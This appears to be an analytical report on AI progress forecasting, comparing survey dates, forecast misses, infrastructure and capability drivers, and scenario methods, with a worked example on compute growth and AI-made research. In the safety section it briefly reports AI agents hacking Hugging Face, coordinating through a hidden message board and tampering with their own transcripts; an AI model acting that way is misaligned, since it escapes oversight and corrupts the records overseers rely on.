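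The gap is therefore weak evidence about deployment but good evidence that the wording of a question affects the answer. Respondents may think of nurses, judges and plumbers when asked about jobs, and of things computers already do when asked about tasks. Sarma and colleagues report that different wording can shift the dates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. Their own review, which language models drafted and RAND staff checked, defines the earlier milestone both as outperforming people at every task and as the considerably easier standard of doing most professions at least as well as a typical person.

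Dates from surveys also have a poor track record. Researchers who studied 95 older predictions found that experts did no better than non-experts, and that forecasters tended to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they made the prediction. The 2047 estimate also falls within that range, as it was 24 years away when researchers made it.

Sarma and colleagues trace expert disagreement to three questions. The capability question is whether current methods will lead to AGI if developers add more compute and data. The takeoff question is how fast AI will improve once it can do what people can. The diffusion question is how quickly the economy will change as a result. Experts fall into three groups based on their combination of answers.

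| Group | Capability | Takeoff | Diffusion | Expected dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalists | Current methods are enough, with small improvements | Fast, because AI speeds up research | Fast | AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s |
| Paradigm shift advocates | AGI needs new methods | Gradual, or too early to ask | Uncertain | AGI in the 2030s or 2040s; 2050s or later for the most skeptical |
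| Economic skeptics | AGI could come soon | Possibly fast inside AI companies | Slow | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later |

Sarma and colleagues use both *Situational Awareness* and AI 2027 as examples of scaling maximalism, although Aschenbrenner starts from computing clusters and Kokotajlo and colleagues rely on automated research. The review's groups of experts help explain disagreements about dates, but they do not separate infrastructure-driven from capability-driven accounts. An expert who thinks current methods would work but that chips, power or money will run out fits none of the groups well. The review covers such experts only under the "persistent bottleneck" view on the takeoff question.

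In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-made solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important problems. These results make it hard to defend the strongest version of some skeptics' argument that current systems cannot make the creative leaps needed to invent better AI designs. However, finding a proof is different from designing and testing a new kind of AI.

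### Eighteen months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts made since early 2025 with the results. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, expected far too little progress, as did the general public. AI experts did better but were also too cautious. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18.

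The table combines Todd's results with two of Epoch AI's 2024 projections for infrastructure.

| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
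| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company | $38 billion in September 2026 (AI 2027) | About $65 billion |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Power capacity of American AI data centers | About 30 gigawatts by 2030 (Epoch AI) | About 22 gigawatts at the end of 2025 |
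| Yearly growth in the number of AI chips | 30% to 100% (Epoch AI) | About 75% |

Errors in benchmark forecasts can look larger than they are. Scores rise slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 100%, so a small error in timing can produce a large error in the score. At low scores, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. Todd admits that he overlooked this. He also set many forecasts halfway between the older, slower trend in AI progress and the faster one that began in 2024, and the faster one continued.

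The misses can be compared more fairly in years. FrontierMath scores were more than three years ahead of Todd's forecast, and revenue was about five months ahead of the superforecasters'. If power capacity had grown at a constant percentage rate from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 30 at the end of 2030, it would have reached 22 gigawatts in early 2030, about four years later than it did. That miss is as large as the one on FrontierMath, but Epoch AI had deliberately assumed only the growth that utilities and analysts already expected, and its forecast for chips was good.

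The largest miss by far was about capability. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open mathematical problem of Millennium Prize difficulty. OpenAI published its solution 28 years before that date. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts put the chance by 2040 at 30% or less, and another quarter put it at 81% or more.

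Overall, capability forecasts probably missed by more than infrastructure forecasts, mainly because of the forecasts about mathematics. The difference is not consistent, since specialists underestimated power as badly as Todd underestimated FrontierMath. Revenue depends on both what models can do and how many chips are available to serve customers, so the revenue misses do not favor either side.

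Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in AI 2027, although the world's compute has grown faster than Dean forecast. If compute alone set the pace, events should have moved faster than in the story. This is only modest evidence that the story overstated how soon AI would speed up research, because the estimate covers many kinds of events, including revenue.

Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic output and employment so far, which fits the view of Narayanan and Kapoor. Prominent public predictions about work have been much less accurate. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 prominent predictions, five of which could be judged by mid-August. The prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 came true. The other four were too optimistic,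 and three of those concerned work, including Geoffrey Hinton's warning that radiologists would soon be obsolete. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are a poor sample, but they suggest that people tend to underestimate AI's progress on tests and expect it to replace workers too soon.

Todd's results are also biased towards finding that forecasts were too low. By October, events may already have exceeded a forecast for the end of 2026, but one that looks too high could still come true. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of the year may turn out to be too high. The forecasts are not independent either, since one unexpectedly fast year for AI would make nearly all of them too low.

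A forecaster with a good record on dates could still be wrong about the causes. The four stories make conditional claims, for instance that progress would speed up tenfold if agents could do AI research. Such claims are hard to test because nobody can observe what happens both with and without the condition. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but he lists conditional forecasting as an open problem.

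### Forecasts that change what happens

Forecasts also influence the events they predict. Sarma and colleagues use the example of Moore's law, which began as Gordon Moore's observation about how quickly the number of components on a chip was growing. The semiconductor industry made it the baseline for its technology roadmaps, and companies invested to keep up because they expected their rivals to keep up too. Moore himself said it had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

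Infrastructure forecasts are especially likely to be self-fulfilling. If utilities and chipmakers believe that AI will need 100 gigawatts in 2030, they have to start building years earlier, and the capacity they build makes larger training runs possible. A forecast that demand will collapse can frighten lenders and stop the same projects. A chip or power forecast may therefore prove accurate partly because many investors believed it.

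A capability forecast has less direct influence, because predicting that a system will produce a proof does not make it able to. The forecast can still attract money and researchers, which may make the capability arrive sooner. Sarma and colleagues point out that the companies investing the most often also make the boldest predictions, so their spending is not independent evidence that the predictions are right.

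Forecasts can also prevent what they predict. If AI 2027 persuaded governments to slow down, its race ending would become less likely, and the forecast would look worse because governments had acted on it. The warning could instead convince a government that it must win the race. Plan A carries a similar risk. Readers who accept that superintelligence could arrive in 2030 but doubt that the United States and China will reach an agreement have a reason to build faster.

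## What a complete assessment should cover

All AI scenarios and models leave something out. The British scenarios have no separate axis for compute, GATE has no electricity grid, and Whitfill and colleagues' main model has no AI researchers. Each kind of omission leads to a particular kind of mistake, so the mistakes are a good guide to what a complete assessment needs.

### The parts, and the errors from leaving them out

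A complete assessment should cover the supply of chips and electricity, including lead times. A chip factory funded in 2028, for example, would not deliver its first chips until 2032 or 2033, too late to relieve a shortage in 2029. The assessment should treat finance separately, because the unbuilt part of OpenAI's Stargate program can be counted as future supply only on the assumption that lenders will not change their minds.

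A complete assessment should include software progress, because without it a shortage of chips looks like the end of AI progress. Analysts also need two numbers to estimate how much research AI does. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates the share of research tasks AI can perform from its research output per unit of compute on those tasks. Agents that need less compute for the same work raise only the second number. If people still have to do a fifth of the work, even unlimited agents make the whole process at most five times as fast.

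A complete assessment should cover who can use AI chips, not just how many exist worldwide. A count of the chips inside China leaves out the many that Chinese companies rent abroad. The assessment should also cover rivalry between states, because export rules could end much of that access within months.

An assessment of safety should cover both whether AI systems behave as intended and whether people misuse them. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face were supposed to work separately, but according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, they coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Filters against malicious users would not have stopped them. Ignoring misuse leads to errors about how soon defenses will be ready. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while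 people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. Planners who assume that defenses will arrive at the same time as threats may therefore be far too optimistic.

Governments and voters can stop projects that are physically possible and fully funded. CFG considered a public backlash, defined as more than 70% of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to shut down AI progress completely, but treated it as an upstream factor and left it out of its nine core questions. However, far less opposition can lead a local council to refuse permission for a data center.

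Adoption determines how much revenue is available to pay for the next chips. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, describes a chain from finance to infrastructure, capability and productivity, in which expected productivity keeps the finance flowing. He sees the central risk as parts of the chain moving at different speeds, for instance when investment grows faster than the gains that should repay it. Herrera has not tested the framework with data, but it shows that forecasts of capability alone mistakenly assume a better model will earn back its cost. The distribution of the gains also matters, because if most of the profits go to a few companies, voters may turn against AI even while the economy grows.

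Analysts also have to study these parts together, because rating each factor separately would miss how one affects the value of another. Convergence Analysis points out that AGI in 20 years may seem preferable to AGI in five, and that easy technical safety is clearly preferable to hard. But if safety turns out to be easy, people might prefer AGI sooner.

The assessment should extend well past 2030. If it stopped in 2030, it would include most of the cost of a chip factory begun in 2027 but none of its output. It would also miss the years just after, when energy is most likely to slow the growth of training runs.

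### RAND's recommendations on method

Sarma and colleagues make eight recommendations in their review for RAND. They advise planners to treat forecasts as material for scenarios, set triggers for reassessing their plans, and ask conditional questions linked to real decisions. The other five recommendations are for better evidence: a wider range of methods, independent tests of influential models, continuous evaluation of AI capabilities by outsiders, monitoring that is fast enough for short timelines, and better tracking inside AI companies of how much research is done by AI.

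A complete assessment should answer conditional questions, such as "If compute growth halves, how much later does AI reach a given time horizon?" An official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether a decision would change the odds. Whitfill and colleagues gave dates for a one-month horizon with and without a slowdown in compute growth. Both dates now look too late, because at its current pace the horizon would reach a month of work in mid-2027. Their conditional claim about compute growth could still be right, and an official considering a limit on compute needs it more than the dates. But the claim depends on their assumption that experiment compute, and not human or AI labor, limits software progress. A full answer therefore needs a second condition, on how much AI researchers speed up that progress.

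Sarma and colleagues want outsiders to test the leading models independently by rerunning them, varying their main parameters and building competing models with different structures. They also propose red teams that look for situations where a forecast fails, and a public comparison of the assumptions behind each model. The physicist who examined the code behind AI 2027's dates showed the value of such testing by finding that the dates hardly depended on the starting point. The testers should be independent of the companies whose progress they are predicting.

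The review also advises planners to choose scenarios that are plausible, consequential and poorly prepared for, even if they are unlikely. If a war over Taiwan would cost $10.6 trillion, as Bloomberg Economics estimates, a 2% chance of war amounts to an expected loss of about $210 billion. However, as Sarma and colleagues acknowledge, this kind of reasoning can justify almost any precaution if the possible harm is large enough. Excessive caution also does harm, which is easy to miss because nobody can count the research that a badly designed rule prevented. Planners should therefore give each scenario at least a rough probability range, which most published exercises do not do.

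### Indicators and triggers

Sarma and colleagues give two examples of triggers that should make planners reconsider any plan based on slow progress: AI completing several-week software projects on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

Both triggers may be close, depending on how planners define them. If "several weeks" means two working weeks and the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, AI would reach two weeks around March 2027 at a 50% success rate. At an 80% success rate, the horizon was only 3 hours in April 2026, so AI would reach two weeks around September 2027. If planners don't specify the success rate in advance, they could disagree for six months about whether AI has met the trigger.

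The research trigger is even harder to define. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the share of Anthropic's R&D work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. It is unclear whether such work counts as "substantially automated" because researchers have no common standard.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose more than a dozen measures and recommend combining them, since each has weaknesses. The measures include how a company divides its research spending between people and computing, what it uses its compute for, and how its researchers spend their time. For example, if a company used AI for more high-stakes decisions while the number of defects in AI-made work was rising, that would be a stronger warning than either change alone. Chan and colleagues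 suggest that governments collect the more sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals.

Sarma and colleagues argue that triggers should not set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests that were meant to stay difficult for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. It is hard to know in advance what a milestone will mean when AI reaches it. But an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal policymaking, so officials would have to prepare their options beforehand. A government could prepare without committing itself by drafting a response early, naming the person who decides whether to use it, and setting a deadline for the decision.

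An organization should not control a trigger meant to restrain it. Anthropic, for example, dropped its promise to pause before announcing that it had met its threshold for accelerated research.

### Lessons from energy and climate scenarios

Climate researchers combine stories with numbers in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, five accounts of how the world could develop this century. They cover sustainable development, regional rivalry, inequality, fossil-fueled development and a middle course. IPBES, the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, explains in its glossary entry *shared socioeconomic pathways (ssps)* that the stories come with projections of population, GDP and urbanization for individual countries. In *The roads ahead*, O'Neill, Kriegler and colleagues (2015) combined the elements of each story in ways that fit research on how those elements affect one another. They intended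 the stories as a basis for scenarios of emissions, land use and adaptation.

When separate teams use the same stories and numbers, differences between their results come mainly from their models. AI researchers have no shared stories and numbers, so when two AI scenarios disagree, readers often cannot tell whether the writers have different theories or started from different figures for compute.

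CFG drew on the climate pathways and Shell's energy scenarios, but it based its figures on its stories, so the figures could not show that a story was impossible. A stricter method would calculate, for instance, how much electricity a story's AI workforce needs, and change the story if the grid could not supply that much.

The comparison with climate science is limited because climate modelers can use physics to calculate how emissions affect temperature, while nobody has an equally reliable rule for how compute affects capability. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, write that conventional energy scenarios take a lot of work, can be inconsistent and rarely undergo stress tests. In their alternative, which they tried on Germany's energy transition, an AI model plays a panel of experts who agree on how the main factors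 interact. A program then finds consistent combinations of these factors and tests their robustness with random shocks. The shocks would be a useful addition to AI scenarios, but the simulated experts are more doubtful because they may mostly repeat opinions from the model's training data.

### Whether a complete assessment can still be useful

An assessment that covers everything could easily be too complicated to help anyone make a decision. Convergence Analysis describes a study by Kilian and colleagues that listed 14 variables with 47 possible values in total, which combine into 15,116,544 scenarios. Convergence Analysis thinks people can reason directly about scenarios with at most four to six variables.

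Analysts can consider every part of a scenario but vary only a few, which keeps the list of scenarios short. If a plausible change to a part would not alter the decision, they can hold that part fixed and write down the value they assumed. For example, an official choosing a site for a data center can probably ignore whether future AI will share its developers' goals, but an official writing rules for AI research agents has to consider it.

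Kilian and colleagues reduced their millions of combinations to four scenarios by surveying experts and using a computer to find clusters in the answers. The result is only as reliable as the experts' forecasts, and any such reduction discards some possible futures. A written list of assumptions at least lets users see when events no longer fit any of the scenarios.

### A worked example

The example below varies the growth of R&D compute and the strength of AI-made research. Compute grows either fourfold a year, as it has recently at some companies, or twofold a year from the start of 2027. If compute grows fourfold and AI-made research is weak, the recent speed-up was temporary and the time horizon goes back to doubling every 7 months. If AI-made research is strong at that same rate of compute growth, AI keeps helping as much as METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests, and the horizon keeps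 doubling every 3.6 months. Slowing compute growth to twofold a year makes both doubling times twice as long under Whitfill and colleagues' rule, assuming AI's feedback on research is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. Every case starts from a horizon of one working week.

| Compute growth and AI-made research | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2029 | Horizon at the end of 2031 | Early indicator |
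|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, weak | 7 months | 35 working weeks | 8 working years | Compute grows as before, but AI's share of research levels off |
| Fast, strong | 3.6 months | 20 working years | 2,000 working years | Compute and AI's share of research both keep rising |
| Slow, weak | 14 months | 6 working weeks | 20 working weeks | Chip orders fall, then software efficiency improves more slowly |
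| Slow, strong | 7.2 months | 32 working weeks | 6 working years | Chip orders fall, but software efficiency keeps improving quickly |

These paths are rough. METR could not time people on a task of 2,000 working years, so that figure shows only that the trend would have gone beyond what anyone can measure. The slow paths are somewhat too low because software progress would slow gradually, with half of the slowdown complete after about a year.

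Fast compute growth with weak research and slow compute growth with strong research produce almost the same horizon, so someone who followed only the horizon could not tell them apart. But the two scenarios need different policies. If research is strong, AI agents do much of the work inside the companies, so rules on how people supervise those agents matter far more.

The table also leaves out software-only acceleration. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calculates that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if AI did all the research, returns to research stayed between 1.2 and 1.9, and no other bottleneck appeared. A horizon that now doubles every 3.6 months would then double every 11 days, and compute growth would matter little while this lasted.

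Suppose that from 2028 the US government requires an independent six-month review before a company releases a new model. Research continues inside the companies, so the rule mainly widens the gap between their internal and public models. With fast compute and strong research, the newest internal model could handle tasks 3.2 times as long as the newest public one. The factor would be 1.8 in the two cases with similar horizons, and 1.3 with slow compute and weak research.

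The government could extend the review to models that companies use internally. If AI-made research is weak, this would barely slow the companies. If it is strong, improvements in AI supply about half of the growth, and the review would delay each improvement's use in research by six months. Companies would lose about three months of progress in the first half-year, a month and a half in the next, and less after that, for a total of nearly six months. Analysts who studied the review and AI-made research separately would miss this effect.

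In all four cases, it would be worthwhile for companies to report confidentially how they use their R&D compute and how much of their research is done by AI. This would be a small burden relative to the importance of the decisions that depend on it, and it would help a government distinguish the two cases that look alike from outside.

Waiting for job losses before expanding retraining and unemployment insurance is sound only if both compute growth and research done by AI are weak. Sarma and colleagues point out that such programs take years of legislative and administrative work. If losses became clear at the end of 2029 and the government took two years to respond, the time horizon would grow over those two years by about threefold in the slowest case, tenfold in the two middle ones and a hundredfold in the fastest. Even then, employers could adopt AI slowly enough to give the government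 time, but it would be relying on them to do so.
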